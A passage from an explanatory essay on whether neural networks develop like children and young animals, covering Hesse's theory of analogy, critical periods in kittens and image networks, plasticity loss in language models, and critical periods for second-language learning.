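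- They prescribed before they tested. Schools in at least two countries had reorganised years of teaching around the parallel before anyone compared it with another arrangement, and a child goes through those years only once.

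## How can a shared mechanism be told from a mere resemblance?

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), the British philosopher Mary Hesse set out when a likeness between two things justifies inferring another. She divided every analogy into three parts: the positive analogy is the known likenesses, the negative analogy is the known differences, and the neutral analogy is the points nobody has examined yet. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, reproduces her comparison of the Earth with the Moon, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates the division with billiard balls and gas molecules. The division applies equally well to a child and a language model.

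| | Earth and Moon | Billiard balls and gas molecules | Child and language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Both are spherical | Both have mass | Both improve with exposure to language |
| Negative | Only the Earth has an atmosphere | Only the balls have colour | Only the child matures |
| Neutral | Does the Moon have inhabitants? | Do both scatter in the same way when they collide? | Do both have critical periods? |

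Hesse allowed an inference about the neutral analogy on three conditions. The two things must share some observable properties, those properties must be causally connected, in the better-known thing, to the feature in question, and the known differences between the two must not affect anything essential to that connection. The inference from human life on Earth to human life on the Moon fails the last condition, because people need air and the Moon has none, however much it resembles the Earth in shape or motion.

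Counting likenesses doesn't distinguish a shared mechanism from a mere resemblance, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) shows. "Has the same colour as" among swans follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of one colour tend to gather in groups, but nobody would expect congruent line segments to do so.

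The same article finds Hesse's conditions too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and suggested that lightning, like electricity, would be attracted to pointed metal. He knew of no cause connecting the twelve properties with this attraction, but his guess was reasonable. The article also objects that what counts as essential depends on the inference. A network's lack of maturation defeats the argument that it must lose plasticity because children do so on a biological timetable, but hardly matters to the argument that both learn common words before rare ones.

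Philosophers disagree about whether an analogy can be evidence. Hesse argued that observable likenesses can make a hypothesis more probable. Bartha replied that a researcher already knows about these likenesses, so pointing them out can't change the probability. In his view, they can only make the hypothesis plausible enough to test. Franklin seems to have agreed, since he ended his list of likenesses between lightning and electricity with "Let the experiment be made."

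### How much a match is worth

If a model learns as children do, it should acquire skills in the same order. But inferring the same way of learning from the same order is affirming the consequent, like concluding from a wet street that it has rained. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, examine arguments from a model's performance to the workings of the mind, and the abstract of a 2021 University of Basel talk on their article identifies this fallacy in those arguments. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) cites their work for the point that a mismatch with human data counts against a model, while a match is necessary but not sufficient for the model to be accurate.

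A match can still be evidence without being proof. Its weight depends on how likely it would have been without a shared mechanism:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{shared mechanism})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{no shared mechanism})}$$

Suppose a child and a network reach three milestones in the same order. Three milestones can fall in six orders, so if all six were equally likely, the two would agree by chance one time in six. If a shared mechanism would guarantee agreement, the match multiplies the odds of a shared mechanism by six. Starting odds of one to ten would become six to ten, which is still below even.

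The match is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism if one milestone requires another. A learner can't combine two words before it can produce one, so if those are two of the three milestones, only three orders are possible and the match triples the odds. If the third milestone requires two-word combinations, only one order is possible. Every learner that reaches all three will then match the child, so the match provides no evidence.

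Four questions follow for anyone who claims that a model develops like a child:

- Do the two sequences match on measures fixed in advance? If not, a researcher can keep looking until something matches.
- Do they match more closely than frequency or difficulty alone would predict? If not, the order may come from the material and not from the learner.
- Does changing the supposed cause change the outcome in both systems? This is Hesse's causal condition in the form of an experiment.
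- Does the analogy predict something new that proves true? A correct prediction moves a point out of the neutral analogy and into the positive.

### Choosing the measures and the time axis

If a researcher compares five unrelated sets of three milestones, and each set has a one-in-six chance of matching, the chance of finding at least one match is 60 per cent. Reporting only that match would make a result that was likely to occur by chance look like a discovery.

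Researchers have even more freedom in choosing a measure. They usually estimate a child's vocabulary from a parent's report of what the child says, but they can judge a model's knowledge from the probabilities it assigns, its internal states or its answers to questions. Shah and colleagues call the rule that connects a model's output to a human measure a linking hypothesis, and warn that a model may fit well under one such rule but not under another.

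Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, give an example from GPT-2, an early language model. It assigns a higher probability to "Snails died the old" than to "The ancient crustaceans expired", because the second uses rarer words. By that measure, the model seems to have learned no grammar. A fairer test compares the probabilities of "is" and "are" after "The key to the cabinet". In tests of this kind, GPT-2 gave the correct verb the higher probability in 79 per cent of sentences with a singular subject and in all of those with a plural one. But when the researchers kept the verb the same and varied the subject, it scored 100 per cent with singular verbs and 95 per cent with plural ones. So whether the model does better on singulars or plurals depends on whether the test varies the verb or the subject.

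Matching training steps to ages gives researchers further freedom, because nobody knows how many steps correspond to a month of childhood. For example, a child might reach three milestones at 12, 18 and 24 months, and a model might reach them at steps 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. If every tenfold increase in steps counts as six months, the match is perfect. If every step counts equally and the first and last milestones are aligned, the model reaches the middle one at the equivalent of 13 months, five months before the child. A researcher who can stretch the axis in any way can align any number of milestones that come in the same order, so the exact fit adds no evidence beyond the shared order. A single rising curve has no order to compare, so it can be stretched to fit any other rising curve between the same two scores.

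Critics make a related complaint about neural networks, likening them to Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that could reproduce any planetary path and therefore did not explain why planets move. Futrell and Mahowald report this complaint and reject it, but it does apply to an axis that can be stretched without limit. The remedy is to fix the conversion using some milestones and test it on others. In the example, the tenfold rule predicts that a skill children acquire at 30 months will appear in the model at step 1,000,000, which could turn out to be false.

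Another remedy is to measure both learners by how much language they have received. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, did this with parents' reports on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In Frank's model, the odds that a child of age $t$ says a particular word grow in proportion to $t^{\kappa}$. If $\kappa$ is 1, every hour of listening counts the same. The estimates for children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, and at 10.6 a child who is ten per cent older has about 2.7 times the odds of saying the word. Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard, and found values of about 1, so only the children's learning sped up on this measure. The finding rests on statistical fit and parents' reports, but the gap is very large, and a researcher who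 compared only the order in which words are learned would have missed it.

### Frequency and difficulty

Suppose three words occur 1,000, 100 and 10 times per million words. One learner learns a word after 50 exposures and another after 5,000. The amount of language each needs to learn a word is the number of exposures divided by the word's frequency.

| Occurrences per million words | Words of language needed at 50 exposures | Words of language needed at 5,000 exposures |
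|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 5 million |
| 100 | 500,000 | 50 million |
| 10 | 5 million | 500 million |

Both learners acquire the three words in the same order, though one needs a hundred times as much data. By the time the slow learner has its first word, the fast one has all three. The order comes from the language and would be the same for any learner that counts exposures, however it stores them. It would also hold for a learner that needed fewer exposures as it went on, as Frank's children did, provided the number needed fell equally for all words.

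A researcher therefore has to predict the order of word learning from frequency alone, and then check whether, among equally frequent words, the model and children learn the same ones first. Frank notes that frequency explains only a modest part of why some words are harder for children than others. The complexity and concreteness of a word's meaning, its grammatical category and its sound also matter. Studies of real vocabularies have tried to find out whether models match the differences that frequency leaves unexplained.

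Shah and colleagues recommend comparing a language model's grammar and other skills with those of simpler statistical models, such as n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. Futrell and Mahowald report that an n-gram model does fairly well on parts of a widely used grammar test, so a network can score well there without having learned grammatical structure. In comparisons with brains, the untrained network is a useful baseline. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) point out in *Contravariance Theory* that networks with random weights often predict brain activity well above chance, though usually less well than trained ones. A trained network's match with a brain is therefore evidence about learning only to the extent that it exceeds the untrained network's match.

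### Changing the supposed cause

Even a close match that frequency can't explain is still a correlation. Shah and colleagues argue that matching learning curves provide only correlational evidence until someone manipulates the training. A researcher might change the order of the data, the training method or the network's architecture, and check whether the course of learning changes as the theory predicts.

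Futrell and Mahowald describe an experiment of this kind by Ahuja and colleagues (2025), who trained language models on English-like text in which every verb stood right next to its subject. The models never saw a sentence like "The key to the cabinets is on the table", where another noun comes between. Matching each verb to the nearest noun would have fitted all their training data, but when tested, the models preferred the correct "is". A model can therefore learn the agreement rule without seeing examples of separated subjects and verbs.

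A child may not need the same input as a model, and nobody can raise a child on edited English to find out. Researchers can add to an infant's experience, as in the crawling experiment with premature babies, but to study the effect of removing something they mostly rely on existing differences between children. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* mentions research finding that children of the Tsimane, an indigenous people of Bolivia, hear very little child-directed speech. If a model needed such speech to learn grammar and these children did not, child-directed speech would not be a shared cause. Natural differences are weaker evidence than experiments, because Tsimane childhoods also differ from others in many other ways.

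Researchers disagree about how alike two mechanisms must be to count as shared. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) uses the philosopher Carl Craver's distinction between models that only reproduce a phenomenon and models that explain it. Craver and David Kaplan proposed that an explanatory model must map onto the parts and activities of the real mechanism. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins later relaxed this requirement, allowing the correspondence to be abstract and the internal structures to differ. The looser standard makes more sense for comparing brains with networks, since a strict one would rule out any shared mechanism from the start. But the correspondence must still be specific enough for an experiment to disprove it, and "both learn gradually" is too vague for that.

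### Predicting something new

Analogies are useful before anyone knows the mechanism, because the neutral analogy, the set of properties not yet known to be shared, suggests things to test. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing new compounds against muscle spasms when one of them, meperidine, made mice curve their tails into an S. Only morphine was known to do that. Schaumann guessed that meperidine might also relieve pain, and tests on animals and then people confirmed it. The tail response was a good clue because two drugs were unlikely to share it by accident.

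Other analogies guided research for years and then failed. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought that atoms gave off light as tuning forks give off sound, and searched the spectra of elements for the patterns of musical harmonics. Quantum theory eventually explained the spectra differently. An early success doesn't guarantee later ones, either. Niels Bohr's model of the atom worked for hydrogen but, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, not for atoms with more than one electron.

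Futrell and Mahowald cite work by Lakretz and colleagues (2021) in which the way networks represent sentences led to new and correct predictions about human performance. This supports the idea that adults and trained networks process language in similar ways. A claim about development needs a prediction about development, such as an error that no one has yet noticed in children but that they should make at a certain point because models make it at the corresponding point in training.

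### When the likeness comes from a shared constraint

Two systems can also match because they face the same problem and the problem has few solutions. Spencer argued this way when he claimed there was a single route to knowledge, as did Piaget when he drew a parallel between children and the history of science. Cao and Yamins call the modern version the contravariance principle, which holds that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it, and the more alike any two successful systems will be. Futrell and Mahowald contrast vision with sorting a list of numbers, for which programmers have dozens of methods. A visual system has to be fast, reliable and able to cope with changing light, so far fewer designs would work.

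Vision is also their best evidence. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered that cells at an early stage of visual processing respond to edges. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that an artificial network develops similar edge detectors if it has to represent images accurately with only a few units active at a time. Networks later built to label photographs developed them too. The likeness revealed that edge detectors are a good solution to a problem that brains and machines share, even though nobody had shown that the two arrive at it by the same process.

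Yamins and Nayebi have formalized part of the principle. They measure a task's difficulty for a given layer of a network by the smallest number $m$ of units the layer must use to solve it. Suppose two networks solve the task, and a linear conversion turns the activity of one into that of the other in two successive layers. Then, in a layer of $d$ units, at least a fraction $m/d$ of the first network's units have an individual counterpart in the second. If the task requires 80 units out of 100, at least 80 per cent of the layer's units have counterparts.

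The theorem applies to networks with similar layered designs that have already solved the task, so it doesn't imply that they learned in the same order, let alone that a child would. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that brains and networks probably inevitably converge on hard tasks, but acknowledge that it isn't obvious how strongly correlations between the two support that conclusion.

One can test whether a shared constraint explains why two learners follow the same sequence. If the constraint lies in the task, a third learner with a very different design should follow the same sequence, and changing the task should change the sequence for all three. In the example of the three words, making the rarest word the most common would lead both learners to learn it first. The word frequencies alone are enough to predict the order for any other learner that counts exposures, but not whether it would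 need five million words of input or five hundred million.

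## Do image networks have critical periods as young animals do?

In the early 1960s Hubel and Wiesel kept one eye of newborn kittens closed for at least a month, then recorded from cells in the primary visual cortex, where the cortex first processes sight. More than 98 per cent of the cells did not respond to the eye that had been closed, according to *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation*. When Hubel and Wiesel closed both eyes from birth, the damage was milder, and over half of the cells still responded to both eyes. When they covered the eyes alternately, so that the kittens never saw with both at once, nearly every cell came to respond to only one eye. They concluded that the two eyes compete for cells, and that a closed eye loses its cells largely because the other eye is open.

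Kittens become vulnerable to the effects of having an eye closed quite suddenly, near the start of the fourth week of life. Their vulnerability stays high from the sixth week to the eighth and is gone after the third month. *Treatment of amblyopia in the adult* adds that closing an adult cat's eye had no detectable effect.

Children can lose sight in a similar way. Amblyopia, or lazy eye, develops in infancy when the visual cortex receives unbalanced signals from the two eyes. The cause may be a squint, a difference in focus or, in the most severe cases, an obstruction such as a cataract. Doctors correct the weak eye and then patch the good one. *Correction of amblyopia in cats and mice after the critical period* (Fong, Duffy and colleagues, 2021) reports that patching is largely ineffective if it starts after age ten, or after the first year of life if the child was born with a cataract.

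Most neuroscientists think that the maturing of inhibitory cells opens the critical period. These cells reduce the activity of neighbouring cells with a chemical messenger called GABA. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes mice that lacked an enzyme for making GABA. Closing one eye did not shift their cortex's responses towards the other eye until researchers gave them diazepam, a drug that strengthens GABA's effect. Other molecules act as brakes that end the critical period. One brake is the perineuronal net, a mesh that forms around nerve cells as the period ends. According to *Regulating Critical Period Plasticity*, lifting such brakes can make an adult's cortex respond to closing one eye as a young animal's does.

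Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2025), in *A Critical Look at Critical Periods*, dispute the first half of this account. They argue that vision shapes the cortex from the moment the eyes open, and that earlier researchers missed this because they measured only the balance between the two eyes. Each side of the cortex at first responds almost entirely to the opposite eye. If that eye is closed in the first week, its connections still mature fairly normally, while those of the open eye fail to develop. The balance therefore looks the same as in any immature animal, which hides the effect of the closure. They define the critical period only by its end. In one of the mechanisms they describe for that end, seeing causes the synapses that carry signals into the cortex to lose the receptors that allow them to change. A kitten's critical period therefore ends partly because of experience and not only on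 a biological timetable, which makes the comparison with a network more plausible than it sounds.

### Blurred images in the first epochs

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2017), Achille, Rovere and Soatto made the original claim that artificial networks have critical periods. They trained a network to sort small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection, into ten classes of animals and vehicles. To imitate a cataract, they shrank each image from 32×32 pixels to 8×8 and enlarged it again, which removed the fine detail. The network trained on only these blurred images for a chosen number of epochs, then on the clear ones for 160 more. They trained a control network on only clear images for 160 epochs.

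Achille and colleagues found that if the training images stayed blurred beyond roughly the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up with the control, and in the worst cases it made three times as many errors. A shorter blur did much less harm, and Raj and Gandhi (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, even use one as a helpful first stage of training. Achille and colleagues also moved a 40-epoch period of blur to different points in training. It did the most lasting damage when it began at around epoch 30, while the network was still improving fast, and little or none when it began late.

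Achille and colleagues also tried other kinds of bad input. Turning the images upside down or shuffling the labels for the first epochs had almost no lasting effect. Adult humans can likewise adapt to lenses that invert everything they see. Replacing every image with random noise did lasting harm, but less than blur did. Achille and colleagues explain that the network learns nothing about photographs from noise, but wrongly learns from blur that they have no fine detail. The filters in the network's first layer support this. After a long period of blur, they responded only to gradual changes in brightness, and they stayed that way after the clear images arrived. Similarly, rearing animals in complete darkness can prolong the critical period and do less damage than a distorted view.

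Achille and colleagues plotted their network's curves beside curves from kittens, and the shapes are similar, but the comparison is looser than it looks. The kittens' curves show sharpness of vision or the share of cells that no longer respond to an eye, while the network's show accuracy at naming objects, and the researchers adjusted the vertical scales to fit. They used data from kittens with one eye closed because there was too little animal data on cataracts to draw a curve. Their network has a single input, and the blur affected all of it. That is closer to depriving both eyes, which did much less to the cortex in Hubel and Wiesel's experiments because neither eye had an open eye to compete with.

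The effect is robust. Achille and colleagues found it in three kinds of network, on both handwritten digits and photographs, and with two training methods. It was stronger in networks with more layers.

### How Fisher information rises and falls

An animal's brain physically rewires itself during a critical period, whereas a network keeps the same connections throughout. Achille and colleagues therefore measured how much the network relies on its connections, using a quantity called Fisher information. If a small change to a weight would noticeably change the network's answers, that weight has high Fisher information. If the change would make no difference, the network could do without the connection. The total over all the weights is

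$$\mathrm{tr}(F) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_w(y|x)}\left[\,\lVert \nabla_w \log p_w(y|x) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $w$ stands for the weights, and $p_w(y|x)$ is the probability the network gives to label $y$. The gradient shows how strongly each weight affects the logarithm of that probability. The formula squares these effects, adds them up, and averages the sum over the images and over labels drawn from the network's own predictions.

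In ordinary training, the total rises steeply at first, as the network learns about the images and comes to depend on particular connections. It starts to fall when accuracy levels off, though accuracy still improves slightly. Achille and colleagues interpret the fall as pruning, in which the network discards connections it no longer needs, and compare it with the growth and later loss of synapses in the visual cortex of macaques. The damage done by a period of blur rises and falls in the same way.

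Part of the fall in Fisher information may occur simply because the network's predictions become more confident, without any pruning. Suppose a network has one weight, which sets the probability $p$ of one of two answers through the logistic function. Its Fisher information is then $p(1-p)$, which falls from 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 to about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99.

A network trained on clear images relies mainly on its middle layers, which handle detail of intermediate size, while one trained on blurred images relies on its upper layers, which handle the image as a whole. If clear images replace the blurred ones early enough, the network can shift some of the processing back to its middle layers. After 100 epochs of blur, this shift no longer happens, and the middle layers remain underdeveloped.

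### A critical period in a linear network

*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) examines why a network would get stuck in this way, using a network simple enough to analyse with equations. Each layer of a linear network only multiplies its input by a table of weights. A single table could compute anything that a stack of these layers can, but stacking them changes how the network learns.

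Kleinman and colleagues gave the network two pathways, like two eyes, whose outputs are added together. Suppose the network must learn a feature of strength $S$, to which the pathways contribute $K_a$ and $K_b$. If each pathway has $D$ layers that start out with equal weights, their equations reduce to

$$\tau \frac{dK_a}{dt} = D\,K_a^{\,2-2/D}\,(S - K_a - K_b)$$

and the same for $K_b$ with the letters exchanged. The constant $\tau$ sets the overall speed. The bracket is the part of the feature that neither pathway has learned yet, and the power of $K_a$ in front of it gives an advantage to whichever pathway is ahead.

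For example, suppose $S$ is 10 and pathway B is blocked until A has reached 1, while B is still at 0.01. When B is unblocked, the two grow at the same speed if each has one layer. With two layers, A grows 100 times as fast as B, and with four layers, 1,000 times as fast. A soon supplies nearly all of the feature and the bracket falls to zero. B then stops growing and permanently loses the feature, even though its ability to change is the same as before.

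Simulations matched the equations. When one of two four-layer pathways was blocked for the first 150 epochs, the other ended up with all the features. The same block in the middle of training affected only the features that the network had not yet learned, and a late block affected none. Kleinman and colleagues also reproduced in simulation a 1972 experiment in which R. W. Guillery closed one eye of an animal and damaged a small part of the other eye's retina. The closed eye later took over only the part of the visual field where the other eye was damaged. Likewise, the blocked pathway learned only the feature that was disabled in the other pathway.

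Unlike the blurred network, the two-pathway network performs as well as ever after the block, because only the amount each pathway contributes has changed. To study lasting damage to performance, Kleinman and colleagues trained linear networks to fill in a table of 10,000 numbers when given 2,000 of them. The numbers came from five underlying patterns. Networks with two or three layers did worse the longer they had first been trained on a table with ten patterns, while first training on a table with two patterns did no harm. The damage also disappeared when the networks were given 3,000 or more of the numbers.

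These networks trained at a constant learning rate, so a declining rate cannot explain the result. Depth and the structure of the data were enough to produce it. When the data allow many solutions, a deep network tends to keep parts of its existing solution, and more data can remove those parts.

### Resetting the learning rate

In the main blur experiment, however, the learning rate did decline. It started at 0.05 and fell by three per cent every epoch, so after 60 epochs it was

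$$0.05 \times 0.97^{60} \approx 0.008$$

A network that had spent 60 epochs on blurred images then saw as many clear images as the control, but at a learning rate about a sixth as large. Achille and colleagues repeated the experiment with the rate fixed at 0.001, a fiftieth of the usual starting value, and still found a critical period, though over a longer time. Their test shows that a critical period can occur without a falling learning rate, but the low rate could still be why the network fails to recover.

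Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, tested that possibility. Pawlak first reproduced the original damage in ResNet-18, a widely used image network, then reset the learning rate to its starting value of 0.1 when the clear images arrived. Most of the damage disappeared. This comparison is fairer than the original because the network now learns from the clear images in steps of the same size as a network starting from scratch, so the small remaining gap must come from the weights learned from blurred images. Smaller resets helped less. Resetting the rate to 0.001 after 20 or 40 epochs made the damage worse, since the rate would still have been higher at that point under the normal schedule.

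Resetting the learning rate also fixed a problem with warm-starting, which means training on the data already available and adding the rest later. Jordan Ash and Ryan Adams found in 2020 that a network that starts from already trained weights learns faster but does worse on new examples, as Liu and Mou (2026) recount in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*. Pawlak pretrained networks on 1,000 clear images, two per cent of the collection, before training them on all of it. This did more lasting harm than the blur, but the reset removed the harm completely.

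Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, explain why a reset may not always be enough. They treat critical periods and the warm-starting problem as one phenomenon, primacy bias, in which early data make a network worse at later tasks. In their account, what matters is the size of a training step relative to the size of the weights. In many networks, multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged. With $\eta$ for the learning rate and $\lVert\theta\rVert$ for the overall size of the weights, the effective learning rate of such a network under plain gradient descent is

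$$\tilde{\eta} = \frac{\eta}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}$$

Lyle and colleagues trained image networks on 10 or 50 per cent of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs, then on all of it for another 70. Raising the learning rate again let these networks match ones trained on all the data from the start, but only if the researchers also kept the weights from growing. If the weights double in size during training, the same learning rate is only a quarter as effective.

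A reset may be less useful when only some of the ten classes were blurred at the start. Pawlak found that the finished network then tended to confuse those classes with the others, and reports that this kind of damage responds less to changes in the learning rate. It is also harder to notice, because overall accuracy can stay high.

### Is a period critical if it can be reopened?

Pawlak concludes that the effects are less catastrophic or irreversible than Achille and colleagues suggested. That is fair for networks, but by the same standard, kittens and mice may not have critical periods either.

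Fong and colleagues kept one eye of young mice closed for three weeks, until well after the usual critical period had ended. When they reopened the eye, the cortex responded to it about half as strongly as normal. They then injected the good eye with tetrodotoxin, a nerve poison that silences the retina for a day or two. Responses to the weak eye rose to normal and stayed there for weeks after the good eye had recovered. Sewing the good eye shut for a week, to mimic patching, improved responses only briefly. Silencing the good eye also produced lasting recovery in cats.

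*MIT study shows how vision can be rebooted in adults with amblyopia*, from MIT News, reports later work by the same laboratory, which found that silencing the weak eye itself for two days can work in adult mice. The silenced retina causes cells further along the visual pathway to fire in bursts, as they also do before birth. When the researchers prevented the bursts, silencing the good eye no longer helped. Nobody had yet tried the treatment on people. Gorzek and Trachtenberg describe another way to reopen the critical period in mice. About 34 days after researchers transplant young inhibitory cells into an adult mouse, its visual cortex again becomes vulnerable to the closing of an eye.

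A critical period is a window whose effects later experience cannot undo. By that definition, networks trained first on blurred images have one, since 160 epochs of clear images fail to repair them under the original learning-rate schedule. Changthe schedule can remove most of the effect, but this is an intervention in the learner, like a nerve poison or a cell transplant in an animal, rather than more experience. The network's critical period therefore depends partly on a schedule that an engineer can change, whereas the brakes on an animal's plasticity are part of the animal.

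### Losing plasticity late in training

Networks can also become worse at learning after very long training, even if early training went well. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, and it matters most for continual learning, in which a network must keep adapting to new material. It differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it had learned.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for plasticity loss in language models of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with five billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on a ninth language, Vietnamese, recorded how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the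 copy.

At first, more training helped the larger models with Vietnamese. Eventually every model got worse at learning it. The two smallest declined right after the first cycle, and a model with 83 million weights after the seventh. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues estimate that a model with $P$ weights begins to decline after $T$ blocks of five billion tokens, where

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \times P^{0.8269}$$

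Doubling a model's size therefore multiplies the number of tokens before the decline starts by about 1.8. For a model with one billion weights, three times larger than any in the experiments, the formula predicts that the decline would start at 1.8 trillion tokens.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues restarted the learning rate schedule for every language, so a decayed learning rate can't explain the decline. Abrupt switches of language can't fully explain it either, since the three smallest models they tested this way also declined when trained on a steady mixture of all eight languages. Growing weights would lower the effective learning rate, but they don't explain every case, because one model's weights were shrinking for part of the time that its learning got worse. Other commonly suspected causes inside the network, such as nearly inactive units, did not consistently track the decline.

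Liu and Mou propose introducing new material gradually to reduce the part of the plasticity loss that abrupt change causes. They trained networks on sequences of unrelated tasks, such as sorting the same images under new random labels. The networks kept their plasticity much longer when each task was blended into the next. Liu and Mou explain that a sudden change can leave the weights in a poor position for the new task that small steps can't get them out of, while a gradual change lets the weights follow a good solution as it moves. Plasticity also declines on a steady mixture, which suggests that gradual change won't prevent the problem entirely. Engineers can also reset inactive units, or shrink the weights and add a little noise.

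This late decline differs from the critical period in the blur experiment. *FIRE* (2026), which proposes another way of resetting weights, cites findings that linear networks do not lose plasticity, yet Kleinman and colleagues found critical periods in them. The two results are compatible because a linear network can keep fitting whatever data it gets, while early training may still determine which of several possible solutions it reaches. The timing also differs. A kitten's critical period ends within three months of birth, whereas the language models grew worse only after extended training, and the larger ones declined latest. The decline is therefore closer to ageing than to infancy, if it resembles anything in an animal.

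### The analogy on the four tests

The blur experiment gives little evidence that the two sequences match on measures fixed in advance, because Achille and colleagues compared different abilities under different kinds of deprivation and adjusted the scales afterwards.

The analogy with young animals accounts for some results that a simple baseline does not. Any learner whose steps shrink over time will be influenced more by early data than by late data, and Pawlak's result suggests that this explains much of the damage. But shrinking steps alone would not make blur more harmful than noise, or upside-down images nearly harmless, and both effects have parallels in animals and people.

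Whether the same cause has the same effect in animals and networks depends on the cause. The learning rate has no known counterpart among the molecules that keep an animal's critical period closed. Competition between two inputs does have the same effect in both, as Guillery's animals and the linear network responded alike to the same interventions. This evidence supports a shared mechanism for how two eyes divide the cortex between them, but it does not extend to the blurred network, which had only one input.

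The analogy has not yet predicted anything new about animals. Guillery's result was half a century old when Kleinman and colleagues reproduced it. Achille and colleagues suggest a possible prediction that an animal experiment could disprove. They propose that the brain may prune its connections because learning has already settled which ones it uses, which would make pruning a result of lost plasticity rather than its cause.

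## Does a language model lose the ability to learn a second language?

When people speak of a critical period in humans, they most often mean one for language. Language models also learn language, so the comparison can be much closer here than with kittens and photographs. But the term "critical period" covers three separate findings about people, and a model might match one without the others.

People who start learning their first language late seldom master it. Most of the evidence comes from deaf people, many of whom grew up in families that did not sign. Those who used American Sign Language from birth or early childhood did better on a test of word structure than those who started later, as Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025) recount in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*. *Input and Age‐Dependent Variation in Second Language Learning*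 describes the case of Genie, a neglected girl who began learning her first language at 13. She picked up words quickly but never mastered English grammar. But she was deprived of far more than language, so her case is weaker evidence.

People who start a second language late usually end up less proficient in it than people who start early. How far they fall short depends partly on which native speakers they are compared with. *Is Adult Second Language Acquisition Defective?* reports that more late learners score within the native range when the native speakers come from more varied backgrounds.

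Adults who emigrate and stop using their first language rarely lose it completely, but young children can. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) cites research on Korean-born adoptees in France who no longer recognised Korean, though some had lived in Korea for up to eight years. But some trace of the language can survive. *Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports that Korean-born adoptees in Sweden and the Netherlands relearned Korean speech sounds unusually fast.

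### When does grammar learning slow down?

Two large studies of second-language grammar used an online quiz that guessed people's native language and spread on social media. *A critical period for second language acquisition* (Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker, 2018) analysed 669,498 people's answers to 95 questions about English.

They wanted to know how learning speed changes with age, which is hard to infer from the level people finally reach. Suppose that speed collapsed at 15 and that mastering a language took ten years. Someone who started at six would have only nine fast years, so final levels would already be lower for people who started at six than for those who started at five, even though nothing changes in the learner until 15. Hartshorne and colleagues therefore fitted a model of the whole course of learning:

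$$g(t) = 1 - \exp\left(-\int_{t_e}^{t} E\,r(s)\,ds\right)$$

Here $g(t)$ is the proficiency at age $t$ of someone who started at age $t_e$, $r(s)$ is the learning rate at age $s$, and $E$ allows for some learners hearing less English than others. (This learning rate describes a person and is unrelated to the one engineers set for a network.) In the best-fitting version, the rate stayed constant until age 17.4 and then declined. This version explained 89 per cent of the variation in the curves, compared with 66 per cent for a version with a constant rate.

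Even native speakers kept improving slightly until about 30. Learners therefore had to start by age 10 to 12 to reach the level of people bilingual from birth. The advantage of starting young takes years to appear. Adults did better than children in *Developmental changes in brain activation during novel grammar learning in 8-25-year-olds*, which covers only the first stages of learning a new grammar.

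The cutoff is disputed. Chen and Hartshorne (2021), in *More evidence from over 1.1 million subjects*, added 461,903 people, scored the quiz in a second way and tried a more flexible curve. Their four estimates fell between 17.9 and 18.3 years. But van der Slik, Schepens and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the original data in *Critical Period Claim Revisited* and concluded that a single sharp cutoff for everyone was an artefact. A continuous decline fitted better for monolinguals, bilinguals and people who had moved to an English-speaking country early. *Critical Evidence*, an analysis of census answers from 2.3 million immigrants to the United States, also found a steady decline with almost no sign of a break. Hartshorne and colleagues give the census less weight because people rated their own English on a four-point scale.

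The decline may not be biological. Flege argues in *A Non-critical Period for Second-language Learning* that late learners may do worse because they get less input, and of lower quality. Chen and Hartshorne confirm that people who start learning English later are less likely to use it as a main language. But that likelihood falls smoothly up to a starting age of at least 30, with no break in the late teens like the one they found in learning.

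### Two theories of the closing window

Researchers commonly explain all three findings by a loss of plasticity, but disagree about its cause. Some think the loss is innate and follows a biological timetable. Within this group, some linguists think children have an inborn capacity specifically for language, which adults have lost. Others point to general changes in the brain, such as the pruning of connections, which peaks in late childhood and adolescence.

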